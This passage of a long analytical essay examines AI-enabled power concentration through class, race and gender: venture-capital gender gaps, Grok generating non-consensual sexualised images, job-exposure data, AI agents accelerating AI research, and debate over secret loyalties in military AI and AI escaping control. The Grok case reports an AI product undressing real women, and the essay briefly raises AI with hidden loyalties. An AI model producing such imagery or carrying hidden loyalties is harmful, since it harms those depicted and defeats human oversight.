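In the first half of 2026, AI companies received 86 per cent of American venture capital, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report on the industry. Across all industries, companies founded only by women received 0.7 per cent, while companies with at least one female founder received 57.1 per cent.

The larger figure is misleading. PitchBook counts a company as female-founded if at least one co-founder was a woman, even if she has since left (WLRN, 2026). Only 13.8 per cent of deals involved such a company, and most of the money went to a few very large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 all-male teams raised $191.1 billion, about 60 times the $3.2 billion raised by all-female teams. They made almost 13 times as many deals, and their average deal was nearly five times as large.

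Men also decide where most of the money goes. They make up 82 per cent of the decision-makers at American venture capital firms with at least $50 million in assets (Lazarus 2026, *Venture dollars to female founders doubled to a record $73 billion*). Women make up 22 per cent of the world's AI workforce and under 14 per cent of its senior executives, according to *The Gender Code* (Cupać 2025). More recent figures are similar. Women were 26 per cent of the people American employers hired into AI jobs in 2025, and held 13 per cent of top AI leadership posts at AI companies in 27 countries (Adkins 2026, *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*).

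The public hears mostly from men too. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) analysed more than 78,000 American news articles and found that headlines about AI named men 14.6 times as often as women. This must be partly because men run most of the companies in the news. Reporters have more choice over which experts they cite, but the articles still cited male experts 4.3 times as often as female ones.

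Klein and D'Ignazio suspect that gatekeeping is partly to blame. They argue that as computer science admitted more women, an elite group dominated by white men split off to form the field of AI. But researchers also had other reasons to move into AI, such as high salaries and the technical breakthroughs of the 2010s, so the timing is weak evidence that they wanted to keep women out. Klein and D'Ignazio do show that a shortage of women is avoidable, since Harvey Mudd College in California raised women's share of its computer science majors to more than half in under a decade.

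None of these figures measures ownership, because a founder may have sold most of her shares and a venture capitalist mostly invests other people's money. They also show who has power over AI rather than how concentrated that power is. If women had made half the investment decisions, the same few companies could have become just as large.

Who runs AI companies may still affect which harms they notice. Klein and D'Ignazio write that research teams led by Black women found misogynistic and pornographic material in LAION's huge collection of images used to train AI. LAION withdrew it only after white researchers at Stanford had studied it. Klein and D'Ignazio present this as a case of people dismissing Black women's warnings. That may be right, but the Stanford team had also identified known images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to distribute, so LAION had a stronger legal reason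 to act the second time.

### Biased products and sexual imagery

Some biased products fail commercially. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned from the records of a mostly male workforce and, as a result, marked down applications mentioning women's organisations. A company that rejects good applicants for being women will hire worse staff, so Amazon had a selfish reason to stop. In other cases, the people a product harms are not the ones who pay for it.

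In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's xAI, made it easy for users to edit other people's photographs with the chatbot Grok. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined 20,000 of Grok's images from the week after Christmas. It found that 53 per cent showed people wearing very little, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women.

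The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample and did not separate edited photographs of real people from images of invented people, so the number of victims is unknown.

xAI at first answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said that users who made illegal images would face the consequences. On 9 January 2026, X limited the public image tool to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office said merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still obtain sexualised images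 of people who, they told it, had not consented.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

The harm from fake images fell more heavily on women than on men, and money offered little protection, since a rich woman's photograph is as easy to edit as a poor woman's. The power involved was also local, because a man can gain power over his former wife by threatening to publish a fake image of her, without being an oligarch. Klein and D'Ignazio cite the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who has shown how abusers use phone apps and internet-connected cars to control their partners.

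xAI's power was much larger. One company decided what a tool available to hundreds of millions of people would do, and it kept the feature running for weeks while women complained. But because one company controlled Grok, regulators also knew whom to investigate. No company can switch off an open-weight image model that someone runs at home. Spreading control of AI more widely would therefore do little to prevent this harm and could make it worse.

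International agreements on AI often contain little about women. Cupać examined the main ones and found that the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, mention gender once. The G20 copied those principles. The guiding principles and code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, written for developers of advanced AI, do not mention gender. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has a chapter of policies on gender, covering pay gaps, stereotypes and women's part in AI research, but countries can ignore it without penalty.

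Cupać recognises that counting mentions of gender can mislead, because general rules against discrimination also protect women. Ofcom investigated X without needing a treaty about gender. A country that followed UNESCO's advice in full would have more women in AI companies and fewer biased products, but the companies could be as powerful as before.

### Exposure and job losses

In March 2026 the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that generative AI could do a substantial part of the tasks in 29 per cent of female-dominated occupations and 16 per cent of male-dominated ones. The highest level of exposure applied to 16 per cent of female-dominated occupations and 3 per cent of male-dominated ones, according to Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report*. The estimates use data from 84 countries, according to OHS Reps' *ILO REPORT*. Women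 were more exposed than men in 88 per cent of the countries, and in the Philippines more than 40 per cent of women's employment was exposed, according to the Manila Bulletin (2026).

These percentages count occupations rather than people, so a rare occupation counts as much as secretarial work, which employs millions. People Matters reports that the ILO classed 82 occupations as female-dominated and 89 as male-dominated, so the highest level of exposure covers about 13 of the first group and three of the second. The gap is smaller when counting workers. In high-income countries, nearly one in ten employed women and 3.5 per cent of employed men have jobs at the highest level, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Change The Job Market Forever* (2026).

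The main reason is that women do much of the world's clerical work. An earlier ILO study found the widest gaps in Europe and Central Asia, where many women have clerical jobs and employers already use a lot of digital technology (UN News, 2025). The study also warned that lower exposure does not mean lower risk, because even a little automation can do great damage where workers have few legal protections.

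The Freedom Socialist Party article says that women are three times more likely to be "replaced" by AI. That is close to the ratio between the ILO's figures for women and men at the highest exposure, but those figures measure exposure to AI, not how many people will lose their jobs. If AI can write half of a secretary's letters, her employer may dismiss her, give her other work or expect twice as many letters.

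Employment data give a better idea of what has happened so far. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, compares American employment in 2017–19 with the period from January 2023 to June 2026. For every extra point on an exposure scale that ran up to 3.5, men's employment grew by 6.3 per cent and women's by 0.2 per cent. Women as a whole therefore missed out on the growth in exposed occupations, though they did not lose jobs there.

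The results differ by education, which the averages don't show. Adkins reports that among people with no more than a high school diploma, each extra point was associated with 8.8 per cent growth for men and a 9.5 per cent fall for women. Graduates of either sex saw no significant change. The analysis cannot show that AI caused any of this, and American companies were cutting secretarial jobs long before chatbots existed. The men's gains also involve relatively few people, because most men without degrees drive lorries, build houses or do other work that chatbots cannot do.

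Later machines may threaten those men instead. In *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, Cerquitelli (2026) finds that language models affect female-dominated occupations more, while AI technologies as a whole affect male-dominated ones more. Exposure in male-dominated work is concentrated in well-paid jobs, whereas in female-dominated work it is spread fairly evenly between high- and low-paid jobs.

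So far, the evidence on jobs concerns unequal harm. Job losses would concentrate power if AI took so many jobs that workers in general lost their leverage, and by then men and women might differ mainly in who lost it first. Women would also lose income in a shift from wages to capital if their share of capital was smaller than their share of wages. This loss is harder to calculate for women than for Black Americans, because surveys usually measure the wealth of whole households, and a wife may have little control over stock in her husband's name.

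### One system or several?

Critics often discuss capitalism, racism and patriarchy together. Whether the three are parts of one system affects what to expect from ending one of them.

The economist Heidi Hartmann saw capitalism and patriarchy as two systems. In *The Unhappy Marriage of Marxism and Feminism* (1979), she complained that Marxists had treated women's oppression as a side effect of class. She argued that capitalism creates a hierarchy of jobs, while hierarchies of gender and race determine who fills them. On this view, competition might explain the large pay gap between data labellers and AI executives, but it would not explain why most of the executives are men.

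Hartmann's best evidence is a conflict between patriarchy and capitalism. In the nineteenth century, many factory owners wanted to hire women and children because they were cheap. Working men then had nobody to keep house and had to compete with people who would accept less pay. Male unions campaigned to keep women out of many trades and to win a "family wage", enough for a man to support a wife at home. Many employers eventually agreed, but if patriarchy had simply been their tool, they would not have resisted an arrangement that men wanted so much.

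Hartmann's theory does not account well for race. She mentions racial hierarchy but analyses only capitalism and patriarchy, and the Black feminist Gloria Joseph objected that this left Black women out. A defender could add racism as a third system and colonialism as a fourth, but it is unclear when to stop adding systems. Hartmann's history also describes some families much better than others, because many Black American women worked outside the home throughout the period of the family wage, often in white women's houses.

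Fraser thinks there is a single system, capitalism, which she defines broadly enough to include unpaid care, nature and expropriation. Capitalist societies moved production into factories and offices and left care at home, mostly to women. In her view, women's subordination is therefore built into capitalism. Capitalism also has a built-in tendency to crisis, because companies use up the time and energy that families need for care.

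Fraser's account explains why a company can boast of its female executives while relying on badly paid nannies and cleaners. But it doesn't easily explain male power in the Soviet Union, which abolished private capital and sent most women out to work. Women there still did most of the housework, and the Politburo, the country's highest political body, was almost entirely male. Fraser could reply that she is explaining only the form male power takes under capitalism. That seems right, but it concedes much of Hartmann's point, since male power must have other causes as well if it survives the end of capitalism.

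Intersectionality is compatible with both theories. Its strength is finding harms that averages hide. In the American employment data, for example, the gap between men and women appears among people without degrees but not among graduates. Pew's earlier estimates showed Black and Hispanic workers as less exposed to AI than white workers. Yet according to the Freedom Socialist Party article, women of colour make up more than 30 per cent of workers in the most "AI-vulnerable" jobs but less than a fifth of the workforce. If both are right, a study of race alone would miss the risk to these women. Intersectionality can identify the group that suffers most, but a critic still needs a theory of employers, families or the state to explain why it suffers.

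The sociologist Julian Go raises three related questions in *Three Tensions in the Theory of Racial Capitalism* (2021). He asks whether capitalism divides people mainly by race, given that it also uses gender and other differences. He also asks whether existing theories are deficient enough to require the new concept, and whether capitalism requires racial division by its own logic or merely developed alongside it.

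The same questions apply to Klein and D'Ignazio's phrase "always gendered". Employers in different countries have divided workers by sex, race, religion, nationality and immigration status. This suggests that employers gain from dividing workers, but not that they need any particular division.

### The class-first objection

The political scientist Adolph Reed and the literary scholar Walter Benn Michaels think that the emphasis on race and gender distracts from economic inequality. In *No Politics but Class Politics* (2022), a collection of their essays, they argue that campaigns against disparities aim to distribute the existing inequality more evenly. If 1 per cent of people owned almost everything, such a campaign would have succeeded once enough of that 1 per cent were women and Black people, even though everyone else would be no better off.

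They support this with figures on wealth. If the wealth gap between the poorest 90 per cent of white Americans and the poorest 90 per cent of Black Americans disappeared, more than three quarters of the average racial wealth gap would remain, because most of it lies between the richest tenth of each group. A policy that created some Black billionaires could therefore greatly reduce the average gap.

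This is a good objection to the view that more female founders would solve the problem of AI companies' power, as the venture capital figures for "female-founded" companies illustrate. But it is unfair to many of the critics, since few antiracists or feminists would call a diverse oligarchy just. Klein and D'Ignazio, for example, want unions, regulation and an end to corporate control of research as well as more women in AI.

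Reed and Michaels prefer universal programmes, which would help Black people and women most because they are more often poor. The evidence from American history is mixed. The Social Security Act of 1935 originally excluded farm and domestic workers, who included roughly two thirds of Black workers. Critics of the class-first view see this as a warning that a programme for "workers" can exclude people by race and sex without mentioning either. Reed's side can reply that about three quarters of the people excluded were white, so the exclusion was also an attack on poor workers in general.

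Some harms do not depend on class. A large pay rise would not have stopped people from using Grok to make sexualised images of a woman without her consent. Redistribution might help her hire a lawyer, but she would also need laws about consent and regulators who enforced them.

### An oligarchy that looks like America

To adapt Reed's imaginary 1 per cent to AI, suppose that a thousand Americans own all of the country's advanced AI and the machines it controls, and that nobody else has any leverage. Five hundred of the owners are women and 140 are Black, which roughly matches the population.

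For Reed and Michaels, nearly everything wrong with such a society would remain, because they were never objecting to the oligarchs' race or sex. Hadshar's definition of extreme power concentration mentions neither, so it would apply in full if the thousand oligarchs made all the important decisions about the future.

Statistics about group averages would make the society look much fairer than it was. Suppose the thousand own 90 per cent of the country's wealth in equal shares, and other people own the remaining 10 per cent, divided by race as wealth is today. Black Americans would own 14 per cent of the first part and about 3 per cent of the second:

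*0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 3% = 12.9%*

The racial gap in average wealth would almost disappear, but outside the oligarchy it would be as large as ever.

A follower of Crenshaw would check combinations of race and sex. The thousand could include 140 Black men, no Black women and 500 women of other races, and still match the population by race and by sex. General Motors similarly avoided a finding of sex discrimination because it had been hiring women, though those women were white.

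Hartmann would look at ordinary households, where men could still leave the housework to their wives or make fake images of them even under five hundred female oligarchs. She would also expect male power to continue after employers no longer need workers, because men benefit directly from women's unpaid work whether or not employers do.

Fraser would probably ask who looked after the oligarchs' children, and whose land, water and data their machines used. But her theory would fit this society less well than it fits ours, because she explains care as something the economy needs in order to have workers, and the oligarchs would not need workers. They might neglect the care of other people, which would be crueller than exploiting it. Such a society might not even be capitalist.

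Cedric Robinson, who thought capitalism tends to differentiate people, might expect the oligarchs to start ranking their subjects by race again. Go's question is whether they would have any reason to. If they could stay in power indefinitely without doing so, racial hierarchy would not be necessary to their rule, even if it had helped AI companies grow. Imagining such an oligarchy does not prove it could exist, and one that grew out of today's companies would start with far fewer women and Black people.

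The case supports one part of the class-first view, that the race and sex of the people in charge do not determine how much power they have. It does not show that race and gender can be ignored, because people outside the oligarchy could have very different lives depending on their race and sex, and a campaign against the oligarchs that ignored this might struggle to keep the support of those who were worst off. Several interacting systems seem to explain these differences more plausibly than a single one, mainly because male power has survived large changes in who owns the economy.

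### Class, race and gender in critical research

Academic critics of AI do not discuss class, race and gender equally. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren searched a database of academic publications in June 2023 for work that combined AI with terms such as "feminism", "racism" or "capitalism". They kept 300 articles after removing irrelevant results and those they could not obtain in English. They then used software to sort the articles into six groups by similar vocabulary. Two of the groups, totalling 95 articles, concentrated on subjects such as capital, labour and surveillance. The table gives the average number of times each term appeared per article.

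| Term | The 95 articles | The other 205 |
|---|---|---|
| "Capitalism" or "capitalist" | 16.1 | 3.7 |
| "Marx" and related words | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| "Class" | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| "Colonial" and related words | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| "Race", "racism" and related words (matched by "raci") | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| "Gender" | 5.6 | 12.7 |
| "Bias" | 3.1 | 14.3 |

Ericson and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary of class and capitalism appears mostly in its own subfield, while race and gender appear more widely. Their figures support this conclusion for race, which is spread almost evenly, and gender, which is more common outside the subfield. The conclusion also groups colonialism with race and gender, but their figures contradict this, since colonialism appears more than three times as often inside the subfield as outside.

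The method is partly circular. Ericson and colleagues chose the search terms and then selected the 95 articles for their vocabulary, so a difference in words like "capitalism" was bound to appear. They acknowledge the problem with choosing the terms themselves and say that the difference is no surprise. A few articles that repeat a word hundreds of times could also raise an average. Word counts can miss arguments too, since an article can describe landlords' power over tenants without using the word "class".

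The split may help explain why so few studies of AI test claims about class, race and gender together. Reed and Michaels could take it as support for their complaint, because the larger group favours the word "bias", which suggests a fault that engineers could fix without changing ownership. But some of the work has changed since 2023. Klein and D'Ignazio's book *Data Feminism* (2020) or its central idea was mentioned in 33 articles outside the subfield, compared with four inside. In their 2024 article on AI, Klein and D'Ignazio write that the book only touched on corporate interests, and that anyone who examines power in AI must now put economic power at the centre.

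## Is the danger a break with present power or its continuation?

Whether they start from class, race, gender or the risk of a coup, nearly everyone in this debate fears that a few people will control the economy and answer to nobody. Some see this as a continuation of present power and others as a break with it. Both could be partly right, because power can become concentrated through small, familiar steps and end up unlike anything before it.

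### How concentrated power already is

Critics can start with Hadshar's own figure that almost six billion people live without free and fair elections. Most people, then, already have little say over their government. A data labeller in Nairobi can vote in Kenya but has no say over what OpenAI does. If "extreme" concentration means that a few people decide for everyone else, a critic can argue that it differs from the present only in degree.

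The best reply is about the limits on power rather than the amount of it. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes posted on an online forum, grants that the world is unequal and that people often abuse power, but lists several things that hold them back, including laws, elections and the spread of money and weapons among rivals. People can also often find out what is going on, and the truth is often more convincing than a lie. These limits support one another, since a court ruling against a president means little if he controls the only army and the news.

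With limits like these, a difference of degree can become a difference of kind. Suppose four countries each have a quarter of the world's military strength. If one attacks, the other three together outmatch it by three to one. If its share grows to 45 per cent, the others can still stop it by uniting. At 55 per cent they cannot, although the country has only gained more of what it already had. Real wars are more complicated than this, and a weak country with nuclear weapons can deter a strong one, but the example shows why the amount of inequality today doesn't settle the question.

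Nobody is close to such a threshold. Even Walmart would need more than 80 times its present share of world GDP to reach half.

People who live under a dictator have already lost some of these limits but still benefit from others. They may be able to emigrate, a rival state may shelter their exiles, and the dictator has to worry about his generals. They would therefore lose something if one group came to dominate the world, though less than people in a democracy such as Norway would.

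In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho makes a similar point using history. He explores a scenario in which AI is a "phase transition" rather than another round of automation, which puts him on the side of discontinuity. But he thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. If he is right, most people would be experiencing for the first time something that other people have already been through.

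### What changes when owners stop needing workers

Hadshar thinks AI could end workers' leverage, while critics point out that owners have been trying to do without workers for two centuries. That trend has been slow in the United States, where labour's share of income has fallen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1960. At that pace, it would take more than 250 years to reach zero. Nobody could predict a collapse within twenty years from this trend, though a critic could still describe one as its completion.

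Carvalho thinks workers displaced by AI may have no better jobs to move to, because AI competes with people at thinking, whereas industrial machines took over physical tasks. He contrasts this with the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who found in their history of technology that machines raised wages only under certain conditions, such as when workers could bargain. In 2023 they expected AI to lower many people's wages without putting everyone out of work. Their forecast partly assumed that AI would not advance very fast, which looks like a poor assumption three years later. Still, Carvalho calls his own scenario a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very bad.

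Being needed has never given everyone the same leverage. American planters needed enslaved people's labour and used violence to get it. Enslaved people still had some leverage, and during the Civil War hundreds of thousands fled the plantations and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. Indigenous people in North America often had less, because settlers mainly wanted their land and could farm it without them. Their situation is probably the closest historical match for what the researchers fear. It suggests the researchers are right that being unnecessary to the people in power is dangerous, and that the critics are right that this has happened before.

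But those settlers needed one another. Rulers who have done without one group's labour or loyalty have relied on another group, such as mercenaries or migrant workers. A ruler with enough obedient machines would need no group at all, which would be a new kind of power. Until automation is almost complete, though, owners will still depend on other people, but on fewer of them.

### How much AI work still needs people

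AI companies are a good place to measure that dependence, because they have the best systems and strong reasons to use them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported on its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

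The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over to agents. A success rate of 46 per cent also leaves a lot for people to do. If a project consisted of five such tasks, each independent of the others, agents would finish the whole project unaided only 2 per cent of the time (0.46⁵). At a 90 per cent success rate, they would finish 59 per cent of projects. The need for people could therefore disappear quite suddenly after seeming secure for years.

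OpenAI's staff give a mixed account of their own importance. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) adds that a person had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

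Google DeepMind found much the same in October. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company did not see its progress speed up significantly. The 88 per cent may exaggerate how much work people did, because it measures changes, not hours. A change that needed one line of instructions from a person would count as much as one that took a person all day.

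A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The apparent contradiction comes from the term, which the article uses for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of this work without making progress any faster than before, especially if the remaining problems are harder.

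The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measured the company's improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The Rundown AI cautions that METR did not run a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

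The research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether the models could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) answer "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*.

The complete loss of workers' leverage is therefore still a forecast. But these figures are better evidence of AI researchers' leverage than of anyone else's. OpenAI could need all its researchers and still sell a system that replaces all the workers in a call centre. If a few thousand specialists are the last people the companies need, they could use their position on behalf of everyone else or accept very high pay and keep quiet.

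### Who would lose

Hadshar argues that most of today's powerful people would lose out if power became extremely concentrated. This seems to be a problem for critics who think AI serves the rich, white people or men, because nearly everyone in those groups would lose out too.

An account based on class can accommodate some capitalists losing out to others. Marx expected large capitalists to ruin smaller ones, and there are many examples. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* retells one from the political theorist Langdon Winner. From the 1960s, a mechanical harvester transformed tomato farming in California, but only growers with plenty of capital could afford it. By 1973 the number of growers had fallen from about 4,000 to 600, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Most owners lost out along with the workers, but which owners survived still depended on their wealth.

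Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, expects something similar from AI. If a law firm replaces its lawyers with an AI system, it saves money at first. But its competitors can buy the same system, so the firm no longer has anything special to sell. He thinks a handful of large firms would survive, all dependent on the AI companies. Other businesses might keep an advantage that AI could not copy, such as a good location, a patent or a trusted name.

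A calculation shows what Hadshar's point does and does not refute about race and gender. Suppose that 1,000 people end up with all the power in a world of eight billion, and that 900 of them are men. A man's chance of being one of them is about one in 4.4 million, and a woman's is one in 40 million. Men would be nine times as likely as women to hold power, but nearly all men would have none.

Her point therefore refutes the idea that extreme concentration would serve white people, men or capitalists as a whole, but class, race and gender could still influence who gained power and how badly everyone else fared. For example, a car dealer in Ohio who lost all influence over Congress might keep his house and savings, while a data labeller who lost her job might have neither.

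Powerful people with something to lose may still not resist, because each may expect to be among the winners. In 1933, German conservatives helped make Hitler chancellor because they thought they could control him, but soon lost their own power. A critic might add that people who have prospered under the present order are used to its protection.

### How many people work on the problem

Hadshar counts only a few dozen people working to prevent extreme power concentration through AI. Critics find this count odd, because socialists, trade unions, civil rights groups and competition lawyers have fought concentrated power for well over a century.

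Hadshar counts only people whose stated aim is to prevent AI-enabled power concentration, while critics count anyone whose work makes power less concentrated, whatever they call that work. Only the critics' total would include a lawyer who sues a cloud company for abusing its monopoly.

Any problem looks neglected if someone defines it narrowly enough. That is no reason to work on it separately if people working on the broader problem already cover it, but it is a reason if their methods would miss it. Some of the dangers that Hadshar describes are of this second kind. For example, a competition lawyer would have no way of finding a secret loyalty in a military AI system. Others, such as the political influence of very rich companies, are dangers that people working in the older traditions already understand well.

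The fact that only a few dozen people work on AI-enabled power concentration is good evidence that the new parts of the problem are neglected, but not that the whole problem is. One of the new parts is checking military AI for hidden loyalties, and the long history of opposition to monopolies does not show that anyone is doing this. Hadshar advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power.

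### Positions that combine the two views

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe argue that they and the AI ethics community have the same opponent. In their view, both present and future harms come from a few companies that can impose risks on everyone else without asking. This argument applies whether a company sells a hospital a system that makes bad decisions or builds a superintelligent one that nobody can control.

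This is a reasonable basis for a political alliance, but it explains some dangers better than others. It fits a company that releases a product too early, but fits less well with a president who orders robots to shoot protesters, since he might have taken control of the AI from the companies. People who agree on who is to blame can also disagree about which harm is worse, and this will matter when they have to choose which harm to prioritize.

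The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh combines the views in another way, by distinguishing decisive existential risks, in which an advanced AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can no longer recover from a shock. For example, fake videos might reduce trust in the news, job losses might make people angry, and surveillance might make it harder for them to organise. A country could survive any one of these, but after all three, an ordinary recession might permanently bring down its institutions.

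Her distinction is about existential risk in general, but it applies well to concentrated power, where familiar steps can lead to a new result. But harms do not always accumulate, because societies also adapt. Rich countries, for example, responded to the upheavals of industrialisation with pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance. Someone who predicts an accumulative catastrophe has to explain why the harms would reinforce one another faster than people could repair them.

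Butterick distinguishes between AI as a new technology, which creates new risks, and AI as a "capitalist instrument", which amplifies old trends such as stagnating wages. He thinks the second matters more for work, wealth and democracy. But his conclusion is close to Hadshar's, because he expects AI to leave people dependent on companies that no longer need them.

In his scenario, people who have lost their jobs get food, health care and other "goodies" directly from AI companies. The American government is too weak to provide these instead. In 2023 it got 84 per cent of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, which would shrink with employment. People would tend to side with the companies in any dispute with the government. They would also lose some legal protection, because the government can't stop someone's unemployment benefit for criticising it, but a company could cut off its critics.

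The weakest step in Butterick's argument is his reason for thinking that companies, rather than the government, would provide all this. He says it is inconceivable that AI companies would consent to high taxes, but governments do not usually need a company's consent to tax it. They would need it only if the companies had already become too powerful to tax, and his scenario is supposed to explain how they become that powerful.

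His historical evidence is also mixed. He compares AI with oil and points to the Gulf monarchies, where citizens enjoy generous benefits but cannot vote out their rulers. He uses Venezuela to show that this can happen in a democracy too, since Hugo Chávez spent oil money on popular programmes while he took control of the courts. But Venezuela had been a stable democracy with plenty of oil since 1958. Norway's oil did not undermine its democracy, but one case can't prove much, and a commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* knows of no other country that was already a rich democracy when it grew richer from natural resources.

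### A paper that calls one danger real and the other speculative

Other writers want to treat the dangers separately. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, classes job losses, bias and concentrated power as observable risks, and misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as speculative ones. He concludes that governments should focus on the observable risks.

El Louadi writes that no AI system has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. This is still true if "autonomous" means without people, as the figures from OpenAI and Google show. But that is a very high standard, because AI can speed up a company's research while people are still involved, and METR thinks this has probably begun at Anthropic. El Louadi also writes that people came up with every major breakthrough between 2023 and 2025. Codex's role in GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that this is changing, although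 it is unclear whether Codex's insights were as fundamental as the new architectures he had in mind.

His evidence that progress has been smooth is poor. One of his graphs appears to show steady improvement since 2012, but he used a formula to predict the improvement from the growth in computing power instead of measuring it. The line would look smooth even if AI had started to redesign itself.

He also shows that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the best models were already near 90, so their gains had to shrink however good the models became.

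El Louadi lists four firms' control of 90 per cent of computing power as an observable harm. He cites Whittaker as one source, but in the remark he quotes, she mentions "three or four companies" and gives no percentage. Akimitsu's figure for the three largest cloud companies in 2026 was 63 per cent. The two numbers measure different things, since cloud computing includes ordinary business software and leaves out computers that companies build for their own use. El Louadi is probably right that computing power is highly concentrated, but the 90 per cent figure needs a better source. He also lists 300 million jobs "at risk" as an observable harm, but this is a forecast too, since it counts jobs that somebody expects to disappear.

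Extreme power concentration fits neither of his categories, since it is a forecast about something people can already observe. The categories may also affect each other, because if AI speeds up AI research, it will do so first inside the few companies whose power he considers the real danger.

### Evidence that would favour one view

People who hold either view would expect much the same things over the next few years, including high profits for AI companies, a falling labour share and a lot of lobbying. Seeing these would therefore not prove the continuity view right. Elections would not be a good guide either, because they could carry on after a break with the past. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future America that still holds elections. Voters choose whoever offers them the most and are happy because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign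 policy and investment and shape what people believe.

Tests of what AI can do may also become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Researchers could learn more from what happens when people refuse to cooperate. They could compare strikes at similar companies that had automated different amounts of their work. If strikers at the most automated companies kept winning concessions, labour leverage would be more durable than Hadshar thinks. If those companies carried on as normal and conceded nothing, she would have much better evidence than she has now. Comparing strikes over time would not be enough, because unions in many countries were losing strength long before AI.

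The speed of change also helps distinguish a break from a continuation. If labour's share of American income keeps falling by about 0.2 percentage points a year, AI is probably continuing an old trend. A fall of two points a year for five years, without a recession or a change in how statisticians measure income, would be hard to explain as part of that trend.

The size of the top AI companies' lead is also worth watching. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap grew to several years, it would support the fear that one company could leave everyone else behind. That fear would look much less plausible if the gap stayed at a few months while AI took over most AI research.

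What happens to today's elite would also help show which view is right. The continuity view would gain support if people who are already rich bought into AI and the new elite looked much like the present one, and the discontinuity view would if billionaires and senators outside AI lost influence about as fast as everyone else.

The clearest evidence might come from a country that had replaced most of its soldiers with machines. If its leaders still gave in to peaceful protests, that would mean they depended on their people for something other than military service.

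## Does warning of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present injustice?

People who think AI mainly extends present injustice often make the distraction claim, that warnings of an unprecedented catastrophe draw attention or resources away from present harms. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to it.

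Critics who claim that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present injustice need to show that present harms receive less attention than they would without the warnings. Showing that AI safety receives a lot of attention is not enough. Suppose a government sets up an office of fifty people to study whether AI could escape human control. The warnings have drawn resources away from a present harm if the government moves those people from an agency that investigates racist landlords, but not if it hires new staff or moves them from the tax office.

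Warnings of AI catastrophe might affect what the public worries about, what researchers study, or whom governments listen to. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others, because people could keep worrying about biased software while their governments stopped doing anything about it.

### Public concern

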